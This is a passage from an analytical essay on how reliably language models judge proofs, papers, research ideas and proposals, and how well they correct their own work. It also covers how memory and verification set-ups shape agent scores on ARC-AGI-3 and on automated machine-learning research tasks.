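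Three of the four proofs the tool missed applied a real theorem where its conditions didn't hold. The tool could not have caught these errors because it examined only short passages around stock phrases. A judge that reads the whole proof could, but it would have to compare the theorem's conditions with an unfamiliar setting, and it might overlook a mismatch because the theorem is so familiar.

### Errors in research papers

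Models have become much better at finding errors in economics papers. In the first four months of 2026, a University of Zurich project used AI to generate 1,000 papers on the effects of government policies. Nobody could afford to have experts check them all, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested whether models could. They drew up a classification of research errors called CRED and measured how often a model detected errors of those types.

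About eighteen months before the study, the best of the first reasoning models detected about 30% of the errors. The best models detected about 83% by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol detected 99% in July 2026. The lowest price at which a model could find half of the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

A 99% detection rate means f is about 1% for a paper with one listed error, which is far better than the rate for any of the proof judges above. But detection got worse when a paper contained several errors. The models' stated confidence was also too unreliable to show which papers still needed a human reader.

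A verifier needs high precision as well as a high detection rate. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real. A model that reported every conceivable fault in every paper would detect 100% of errors but be useless. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott assessed precision with an expert's help, but for an earlier model, Codex 5.5. The 99% detection rate therefore has no matching precision figure, and a system that discards every paper with a reported error could be discarding many good ones.

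The errors also belong to known types. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott give the example of a paper that reports downloading census data, using a particular regression method and finding an effect of 15 percentage points. A verifier can check each claim separately. They don't claim their list of error types is complete, and they expect it to grow.

A new research method could fail in a way that is not on the list, and the 99% catch rate does not measure how often a model would notice such a failure. If only one error in ten were of a new type and the model caught 30% of those, its overall miss rate would rise from 1% to about 8%.

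### Whether an idea is new

Systems that generate research ideas often use a language model to decide which are novel. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six models as judges, all versions of GPT-5 or Claude from 2025 and 2026. They took examples from submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The novel ideas came from highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The less novel ones came from rejected papers with the opposite reviews.

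In a second version of the test, Sternlicht and colleagues paired highly rated human ideas with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt, without access to the literature. They assumed that Claude's ideas were less novel. To check, they showed 30 pairs to a computer science professor without revealing who had written each idea. The professor chose the human idea in all 30, including the 25 that the best judge had got wrong.

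The judges were very sensitive to the prompt's wording. One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and another asked the same question without mentioning reviewers. On pairs with a generated idea, removing the mention of reviewers cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Each judge gave six verdicts per pair and an even split counted as a failure, so some of the lost accuracy may be indecision, which is no help in selecting ideas either.

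Testing a judge on human papers would not have revealed the problem. On pairs of human ideas, the same prompt change shifted GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21, so GPT-5.4 would have looked like the steadier judge.

Giving judges more information didn't reliably help. Adding five related abstracts raised accuracy by at most 16 points and sometimes lowered it. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after reading a paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing ingredients. GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited literature searches scored 11 points lower than Opus 4.6 with the simpler set-up and cost ten times as much.

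This instability makes it hard to trust claims that one idea generator is better than another. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared pairs of generators, changing the judge's prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger generator's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points.

Judges that give scores have a different weakness, which is that they tend to avoid the extremes of the scale. Schopf and Färber (2026) assembled 1,381 research ideas with expert novelty scores from 1 to 5 in *Is this Idea Novel?*. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models on these ideas and found that their scores clustered around the middle. Best-of-n depends on telling the best candidates from the good ones, which is difficult if most of them get similar scores.

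Scores may also depend on how authors describe their work. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, looked at 99,245 articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. ChatGPT gave higher scores to abstracts with phrases that claimed novelty, and in 30 of 34 fields the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour. These papers may be more novel, so this doesn't prove that the phrases raised the scores. If they did, picking the highest-scoring of many drafts would favour those that claim novelty.

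Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared model judges directly with experts. They gave GPT-5.5 the earlier work behind a published paper and had it write five research questions. Judges then compared these with the paper's own question. Across 50 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated GPT-5.5's questions as less obvious than the paper's in 82%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 52%. Of two human experts, one preferred the paper's question in 78% of cases and the other in 56%.

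The model judges' figures are less damning than they look, because GPT-5.5 won if any of its five questions outscored the authors' one. A judge that scored at random, without ties, would have favoured GPT-5.5 five times out of six. The experts' preference is harder to dismiss, since they usually preferred the authors' question even to the best of GPT-5.5's five. But there were only 50 cases, and the two experts agreed in just 60% of them.

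Training on expert ratings may produce a better judge. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Existing automated judges agreed only weakly with these ratings. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on them beat the leading models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human reviewers. However, the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued probable truth above novelty, so a judge trained to match their ratings could mark down the most unfamiliar ideas.

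### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

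Most of the work went into finding proposals that the researchers agreed about. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, once Baig and colleagues kept only judgments in which the researcher was strongly confident. They then kept only pairs whose proposals differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

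Of the 19 models tested on 92 pairs, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. A random guesser would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 independent random guessers would score about 60% on average. The top score alone is therefore weak evidence of any skill.

Fable 5 scored 48% with low reasoning effort and 60% with maximum effort, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. None of the other four models compared improved in both formats. But all these results come from the same 92 pairs, which contain only 50 different proposals.

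The lowest-scoring model got about 41%. With so few pairs, that could be chance, or the model could have a consistent preference that the researchers don't share.

Baig and colleagues found a possible source of such a preference. Researchers and models received the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its motivating question, but the models often judged proposals on that basis anyway. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs that shared one, though there were only 18 such pairs. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points.

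A low score on TASTE shows that a model predicts these researchers' preferences poorly. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research, so the labels may partly reflect the shared tastes of a small field. A model with excellent but unusual judgment would also score badly.

### Right answers, lists of faults and familiarity

The tasks in these studies differ in more than familiarity, and none of the studies varied familiarity while holding the rest fixed, so the results don't establish that models judge worse because a task is unfamiliar. The novelty judges failed on ideas in machine learning, a field their training data presumably covers well. The experts behind TASTE barely agreed with one another before discussion and filtering, which lack of familiarity can hardly explain.

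Having a right answer to compare with clearly helps a judge catch wrong final answers, but it is less useful when the fault lies in the argument. When Mahdavi and colleagues gave their judge a marking guide based on a known solution, it accepted about 7% of the solutions with wrong final answers, down from 44%, and it accepted more of the right ones. The guide made little difference on the competition proofs, where only 24% of the proofs the judge accepted were correct, compared with 23% without it.

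Language models can also judge better when asked about a specific fault. The experts in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues complained that GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and tied too closely to a single earlier paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed this fault when scoring novelty but detected it when asked about it directly. On a scale from 0 to 3, where lower is better, its scores for this fault averaged 0.47 for the authors' questions and 1.35 for GPT-5.5's, even counting only the best of each five. This fits the high detection rates on CRED, where the errors also belong to a list of known types.

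Models are much worse at writing a list of criteria than at applying one. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether individual programs were correct and to write test suites that would check the same thing. The models judged programs fairly well, but their test suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, often because the suites tested for requirements that weren't in the task.

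When Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in answer keys, models detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check an entry that is on the page, but has to think of a missing one without any cue. Models could easily show the same gap when checking a list of research errors.

Most of these models answered without reasoning first. Reasoning closed the gap on tasks with a simple rule to apply, but it didn't reliably fix the test suites. Discarding any suite that rejected a program known to be correct worked better. Before this filtering, the suites wrongly rejected 58% to 92% of correct programs. The suites that remained wrongly rejected at most about 5%, but only 5% to 39% of suites remained. An open research question may have no known correct answer to try the checks on.

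## Self-correction with and without outside feedback

A verifier can only keep an attempt or throw it away. If almost every attempt at an unfamiliar problem is wrong, there are few correct ones to keep, so many systems ask the model to revise a faulty attempt instead. The model then has to notice that something is wrong, locate the mistake and fix it. In the earlier example about common divisors, a program detected and located the mistake, and the model only had to do one multiplication.

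### When revision raises accuracy

A model that revises its answers will change some that were already right. Let a be the share of answers that are right before revision. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the spoil rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Revision then changes accuracy by

(1 − a) × repair rate − a × spoil rate

The rates in these two examples are hypothetical. Suppose a model first gets 80 of 100 familiar problems right, then corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. It gains six right answers and loses four, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. On 100 unfamiliar problems, suppose it first gets 20 right, then corrects 5% of its wrong answers and spoils 25% of its right ones. It gains four right answers and loses five, so accuracy falls from 20% to 19%.

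Revision fails in the second case because the repair and spoilage rates are worse, not because accuracy is low. At the familiar rates, the model would repair 24 of the 80 wrong answers, spoil one of the 20 right ones and finish with 43 right. Lower accuracy leaves more answers to repair, so unfamiliarity makes revision harmful only if it worsens the two rates enough to outweigh this.

It could well do so, because both rates depend on how well the model judges its own work. If a model changes only the answers it rejects, it can repair at most 1 − f of the wrong ones and spoil at most 1 − t of the right ones. One judge rejected only 17% of a strong solver's wrong mathematics solutions, so corrections that relied on it could repair at most 17% of them.

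Repeating the revision doesn't get around this. If the two rates stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches

repair rate / (repair rate + spoil rate)

That is 86% in the familiar case and 17% in the unfamiliar one, wherever accuracy starts.

### Revising without outside information

Early studies of intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to correct itself without outside feedback, often reported gains. Later work cast doubt on many of those gains, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks this way. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues argued in a 2024 survey that impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons had made self-correction look better than it was.

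Some of the reported gains relied on an answer key, which someone with a new problem doesn't have. If an experimenter uses the key to send back only the wrong answers, the model never revises a right one, so revision can't lower accuracy.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) asked whether models fail to correct themselves because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. Tsui planted the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, in either the user's message or the model's own reply. Other tests planted errors in longer mathematical solutions. A model that recovers the right answer from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of identical errors in its own reply would have a "blind spot" of 1 − 28/80, or 65%.

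Across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most standard datasets of example answers, the median answer contained no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", while in two large datasets written by reasoning models the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning on about 5,300 examples of corrected errors also removed most of the blind spot.

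This suggests that much of the failure is easy to fix, but only for errors a model can already recognise. Tsui also collected models' own uncorrected mistakes and presented them as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They could have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. The experiment used mostly familiar mathematics. Mistakes on an unfamiliar task are probably more like the models' own uncorrected mistakes than like a planted "1 + 1 is 3", so removing the blind spot may help little there.

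It also cannot show how "Wait" would affect a right answer, because all of its planted examples contain an error. Prompting a model to doubt itself could make it spoil more right answers as well as repair more wrong ones. In OMEGA's simplest puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the correct answer and then abandoned it as it continued reasoning.

Small models can struggle to correct their mistakes even when they are given the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own failed reasoning and the correct answer, and asked them to write a hint that would help without revealing the answer. The models then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Some of that gain could come from simply having a second try, since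 the models sample at random. The questions were ordinary arithmetic and logic, so these models were poor at locating and explaining their mistakes even on familiar material.

### Where a second look helps

Stav and colleagues had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without tools or outside feedback. They published how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so both rates can be calculated. The ranges below cover all five models.

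| Task | Accuracy before revision | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a logical formula (SAT) | 35–97% | 50–100% | 0–6% |
| Hard reasoning (BBEH), written answers | 17–81% | 9–24% | 0.5–25% |
| Hard reasoning (BBEH), multiple choice | 28–84% | 11–27% | 3–38% |
| Expert questions (HLE), multiple choice | 10–34% | 10–19% | 27–77% |

Solving a SAT problem means setting each variable to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding such a setting can take a long search, but a model can check a candidate one clause at a time. It can therefore reliably notice and locate a fault without outside help, and the effect appears in both columns.

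On the expert questions, accuracy rose for all five models, even though they changed a large share of their right answers to wrong ones. DeepSeek V3.1 corrected 17% of its wrong answers and changed 63% of its right ones to wrong, but its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20% because it started with far more wrong answers than right ones. If those rates held, further rounds would raise its accuracy to no more than about 22%. Four of the five models started at or below the score expected from guessing among six options, so some of these changes are probably one guess replacing another.

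This kind of gain is a poor reason to trust self-correction on unfamiliar problems. Asking DeepSeek to recheck a correct answer to a hard question would usually result in a wrong one. Revision also takes one or two extra model calls, and Stav and colleagues did not compare it with using those calls for fresh samples and a vote.

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors, as they might if their remaining errors are harder. The Gemini Pro models, the strongest in the study, repaired the smallest share on written reasoning questions, at 9%. But they repaired 25% on the multiple-choice version, close to the highest share, and all of their few SAT errors. Their spoil rates were as low as or lower than every other model's on all four tasks, so a strong model may gain little from reviewing its answers but also risks less.

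Stav and colleagues had two language models rate each task in BBEH, and revision helped more on tasks whose answers were rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). On film recommendation, which offers little to check or reason through, revision left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. In the word game Codenames, where many clues are reasonable, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse. None of the other models did this, but it's a risk for any task without a clear standard, since a model that always finds something to change will discard good answers along with bad ones.

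None of these tasks was chosen for being unfamiliar. SAT is a textbook problem, and the expert questions are hard but come from established fields. Still, the results suggest that self-correction might work better on an unfamiliar problem whose answers are easy to check, such as a new puzzle with stated rules, than on a familiar problem whose answers are hard to check.

### Acting on correct feedback

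Outside feedback can detect and locate errors, so that the model only has to repair them. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this repair step separately in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They asked 19 models for short texts that met exact requirements, such as a set number of words, certain words in certain positions, or sentences of limited length. After each draft, a program listed every remaining fault. For example, it might report that the text had 112 words instead of 100, so the model had to delete 12. The models could revise up to eight times.

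Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The best current models now have little trouble acting on exact feedback, at least for simple edits like these.

Among weaker models, size was a poor predictor of performance. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, ahead of Qwen3 32B at 56.0%. Llama still led each of three other models by 42 to 77 percentage points when both started from the same text, so better first drafts don't explain the difference. One Qwen3 model typically left the word count unchanged when told to make a small correction.

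The program also protects good drafts, since it stops the process as soon as one passes. With a spoil rate of zero and a constant repair rate, accuracy after T rounds is

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − repair rate)^T

In the illustrative unfamiliar case, where accuracy starts at 20% (a = 0.2) and the repair rate is only 5%, feedback would raise accuracy to 47% after eight rounds and 94% after fifty. Without feedback, the same repair rate led to a ceiling of 17%.

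Later rounds are often less promising than this assumes. Jiang and colleagues found that failing models tended to repeat earlier drafts word for word, and that those that did were much less likely to succeed later. Deleting the earlier conversation helped them stop repeating themselves but didn't reliably raise final success. A system that revises an attempt fifty times may therefore try far fewer different solutions than one that draws fifty samples.

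The requirements were familiar, and the feedback identified the exact fault. On an unfamiliar task, feedback is more likely to be a surprising result that the model has to interpret.

### Games with no stated rules

ARC-AGI-3 tests this directly. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning benchmarks and competitions, released it in March 2026. Its games are invented, turn-based and played on a coloured grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each game has several levels and at most seven actions. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or what counts as winning, so the player has to try things and watch what changes.

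The score, relative human action efficiency, combines the number of levels a player completes with the number of actions taken, compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means matching the human baseline throughout, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Leading models at first scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another, on games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

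The two set-ups differ in what the model retains between moves. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises the history when it becomes too long, a step known as compaction.

GPT-6 Astra gained more from memory than from extra reasoning. In the standard set-up, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, it scored above 98% at every effort level from medium up, and the runs cost less because the model needed fewer steps.

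OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the official set-up held back GPT-5.6 Sol by discarding its private reasoning after every action. The model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest moves. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

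OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the test, but ARC Prize found an even larger gap with GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who devised ARC-AGI, accepted company-specific settings as long as the settings and costs are clear, though he noted "a potential parity issue" when companies use different ones.

### What Schema adds

Better memory preserves what a model has learned but doesn't check whether it is true. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set-up that makes this check. The model writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts what each action will do. The set-up replays every past move and reports where the program's prediction differs from what happened. Once the program fits the record, the model can use it to search for a sequence of actions that should reach a goal, without making any real moves. During play, the set-up compares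 each result with the prediction and cancels the rest of the plan at the first mismatch.

Results for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort show how much a set-up can change the performance of one model on the same 25 public games:

| Set-up | What the model has to work with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official, July 2026 | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | Its earlier reasoning and summaries of old moves | 38.3% |
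| Codex, a coding tool | Lasting notes and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
| Schema | A program checked against all past moves | 96.7% |

The first two scores come from OpenAI and the last two from Zeng and colleagues, so the setups may differ in other ways. The overall pattern holds for other models too. Claude Fable 5, for example, rose from 58.7% in Anthropic's coding tool to 99.2% in Schema. No one retrained either model.

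To find out which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues changed or removed one at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games, measured by the number of actions in the human baseline:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| Theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
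| No checks during play | 52.4% |

Every change made the results worse, and removing the checks during play had the largest effect. With one model and ten games, the order of the middle three could easily differ on a rerun. In one level, the model treated refuelling stations as reusable when each worked only once. It carried on for 42 actions after its first failed prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Without the checks, 58% of actions across the ten games came after a prediction had failed within the same plan.

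The replay helps prevent the model from making a working program worse when it revises it. In another game without the replay, the model revised its program to fix a problem on the current level, but the new version did worse on earlier levels, and the share of past moves it predicted correctly fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. A replay would have shown the model this damage immediately. A model revising an essay or a proof on its own has no comparable check.

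A game with fixed rules never rejects a correct program, so the verifier rate t is 1. But f isn't zero, because a wrong program can fit everything seen so far. The assumption about refuelling stations, for example, fits every observation until the player returns to a station. New actions can expose such errors, so f falls as the model explores, especially if it chooses actions for which rival theories predict different results. By contrast, a language model that reads the same proof ten times may repeat its first misjudgement.

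The program also remains useful over long runs. In MazeBench, a maze of 256 connected rooms, GPT-6 Astra discovered that the player slides on ice and wrote this rule into its program. About 25,000 actions later, after the system had summarised its conversation at least 20 times, it used the rule to plan a 38-move route through a different ice maze, and every prediction along the way was correct.

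### Puzzles that come with their own tests

Its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, also gives a model something to check against, though it has no game to explore. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some rule is applied, and the model must apply the same rule to a new grid. It can write its guess at the rule as a program and run it on the example pairs. A program that fails on any pair is wrong, but one that passes them all may still have the wrong rule, since there are only a few pairs to test it on.

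The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, according to ARC Prize. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% and that the winner had scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Competition entries must run offline on limited hardware. Commercial models have scored a little higher, with GPT-6.2 listed at 95.8% in ARC Prize's *Results*.

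*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading competition entry built on an open model. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs separately, and another inspects and revises their solutions. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tries short batches of actions and uses files that outlast its working memory to record which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. The entry scored 87.2% and 75.6% on the public leaderboards without any training on the test games. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than one component, so we can't tell from the scores how much the checks and notes contributed.

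### Are the games still unfamiliar?

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score is the clearest evidence so far that a model can handle something new when its actions produce informative results. It's also evidence that low scores on unfamiliar tasks aren't fixed limits, since the best published score rose from under 1% to almost 100% in about four months.

A sceptic could reply that the games became more familiar over that time. Anyone can download the 25 public games, and a company could train a model on thousands of imitations. ARC Prize says the games can't be memorised because it keeps a hold-out set hidden. This prevents a model from learning the solutions to the hidden games in advance, but it could still learn what such games tend to be like, for instance that a coloured shape probably has to match a target. Companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much of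 this happened.

The reply is more serious for Schema's ARC-AGI-3 scores, which all come from the public games. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, three months after those games became public. But familiarity can't explain the difference between set-ups, because the model had the same training in each. A model that had memorised solutions should also have needed less help from memory and checking. The comparison is good evidence that models learned during play, though it doesn't measure how much earlier practice helped them learn.

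Results on a newer benchmark, DiG-bench, are somewhat reassuring because there was little time to train on its games. This collection of text games with hidden rules came out in August 2026, only weeks before GPT-6 Astra. At maximum reasoning effort, the model won 19 of the 21 public games in the basic set-up and all 21 in Schema. Its earlier training may still have included similar games.

Progress on one kind of puzzle hasn't always carried over to another. On ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. Exploring a game may be harder than solving a static puzzle, and the list doesn't specify the set-up behind each score. But one would also expect this gap if smaller models had become good at a familiar format without getting much better at exploring.

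A better test would be to train copies of one model on different amounts of ARC-like material, then compare them on hidden games in the same set-up. Without such a test, comparisons between set-ups are better evidence about adaptation than the rise in scores from one model to the next.

The games also test only a fairly narrow range of novelty. ARC Prize builds them from basic ideas such as objects and movement, and people can solve all of them. In OMEGA's terms, they probably require new combinations of known ideas more often than new methods. ARC Prize appears to see a similar limit, since Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas.

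The games also give unusually good feedback. A move produces a visible result at once, the rules don't change at random, and a player can make thousands of moves. Schema relies on this feedback when it abandons a plan after one failed prediction. In a machine-learning experiment, a surprising result might be noise, and finding out could take many more runs, each lasting hours. An agent that revised its theory after every surprise there would damage good theories as well as fix bad ones.

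## Research tasks that can be scored automatically

A machine-learning experiment gives slower and noisier feedback than a move in a game, but it usually produces a number, such as a model's accuracy on test questions. An agent (a language model that runs code and uses other tools over many steps) can use that number to decide what to try next without waiting for a person. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains how Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program reduces this process to a short loop. The agent edits a training script, runs it and keeps the change only if the score improves.

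Suppose one change in 50 helps. An agent that tries 100 independent changes has an 87% chance of finding at least one that helps, and finds two on average. The rest take time and money but do no lasting harm, because the agent undoes them. The loop also has an advantage over drawing separate samples, because each improvement becomes the starting point for the next.

All this depends on the score being right. Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives slightly different results, so a useless change can look like an improvement. This is the false-accept problem again. If 2% of changes help (p = 0.02), and the agent accepts 90% of the helpful changes and 5% of the useless ones, then out of 100 changes it keeps about 1.8 that help and 4.9 that don't, so only 27% of the changes it keeps are real improvements.

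A higher score can therefore be due to luck. Even a real gain may apply only to the data the agent was working with, or come from adjusting the settings of a known method rather than from a new idea.

### Close to the published result, but below the starting point

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) contains five tasks built from prominent 2025 machine-learning papers. The agent received each paper's data, scoring program and baselines (older comparison methods), but not the paper's own method, and had to beat the baselines. It used GPT-5 and had three runs per task, each limited to 12 hours and $10 of model use.

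| Task and measure | Average of three runs | Best of three | Best supplied baseline | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones (accuracy) | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens (macro-F1) | 14.0 | 41.9 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| Matching images to text (recall) | 37.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Explaining time-series predictions (first of two measures) | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
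| Reusing experience in reinforcement learning (return) | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

The best run on the first task reached 91% of the published accuracy, while the supplied baseline reached 99%. Only one of the 15 runs beat the baseline overall. That run also beat the published method for explaining time-series predictions, but only on one of the task's two measures. On the other, it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573.

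Repeated runs can fix some of the failures. Two of the three runs on the materials-science task produced no valid result and counted as zero, so the average is a third of the best score. But the agent also kept returning to the same ideas. In more than 20 runs on the first task, the methods had different names, but all of them combined small sets of added weights with a penalty for changing what the model had already learned. More runs would mostly have produced more versions of that method.

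Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave the agent the main idea behind each withheld method, and it still failed to beat the baselines, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle. On the reinforcement-learning task, it wrote a sensible plan based on the idea, but the part of its program that was supposed to generate extra training data never produced any. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 didn't help either.

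GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The comparison with the baseline is still useful for reading newer results, because an agent can reach a high percentage of the published score and still do worse than the baseline it started with.

### Simple and complicated searches

A more elaborate search might get better results from the same model. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six search strategies on 18 machine-learning tasks. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same tools for editing and running code. Each strategy had three runs per task, with 100 experiments per run, for 324 runs in total.

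Each strategy's score is its improvement over the baseline as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible scores. Raising accuracy from 60% to 79%, for example, counts as 0.19. A tree search, which keeps several lines of work open and returns to the most promising, averaged 0.193. Autoresearch, which builds only on its current best version, averaged 0.192. The other four strategies scored between 0.132 and 0.178.

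Autoresearch and the tree search nearly tied overall, but their results differed widely on individual tasks. On one task about learning image features without labels, autoresearch improved the score by 0.003 and the tree search by 0.113. On a task about training with privacy guarantees, autoresearch gained 0.054 and the tree search gained nothing. Zou and colleagues found that autoresearch ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped, but sixth where most changes failed. It discards any change that doesn't immediately raise the score, so it can't build on a change that helps only after a second one is made.

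They then built a strategy that starts like autoresearch and branches out when progress stalls. It averaged 0.208, the highest score. This somewhat supports their explanation, but the lead is small, and they tested the strategy on the same 18 tasks whose results had led them to it.

Most of the gains held up on hidden data. The agents saw only validation scores while they worked, and Zou and colleagues tested each run's best version once on separate data. The average difference between the validation and test improvements was between 0.02 and 0.05, depending on the strategy. However, the scoring slightly overstates the gains because it counts any result below the baseline as zero, so unlucky losses don't offset lucky gains in the average.

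Experience from earlier tasks also seems to speed up the search more than it improves the final result. Qin and colleagues gave five agents a series of related tasks, usually with 30 minutes per task, and compared agents that kept their files and history with copies that started fresh. The agents with experience led by an average of 24 points out of 100 on hidden data a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the end.

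### Training a small model in fewer steps

The newest models have made much more progress on a single, well-studied problem. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* described 153 runs by 18 models on a "speedrun", where the aim is to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed level of error in as few steps as possible. The agents could change the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, and had eight powerful processors and no internet access. They started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600.

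| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Days of work | Share of gap to human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap in its first day and another 41% over the following week, so it was still improving long after the GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym had stalled. The exact ranking of the models is less certain. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the best. After a day, Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps, while two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54.

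To guard against lucky scores, the agent had to train each proposed record eight times. A program that the agent couldn't change accepted the record only if the average loss, a measure of prediction error, was below 3.27859 rather than the official target of 3.28. Prime Intellect estimates that this leaves about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on luck alone. In the earlier example with 100 changes, cutting the false-accept rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise the share of kept changes that really help from 27% to 95%.

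Testing every idea eight times would use up the budget, so the agents had to choose which ideas to test fully. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one run, or treated a bug in their own code as proof that the idea didn't work. Stronger models ran borderline ideas three times and saved the full test for those likely to pass. Many of them also measured the noise themselves and found that Prime Intellect's instructions slightly overstated it.

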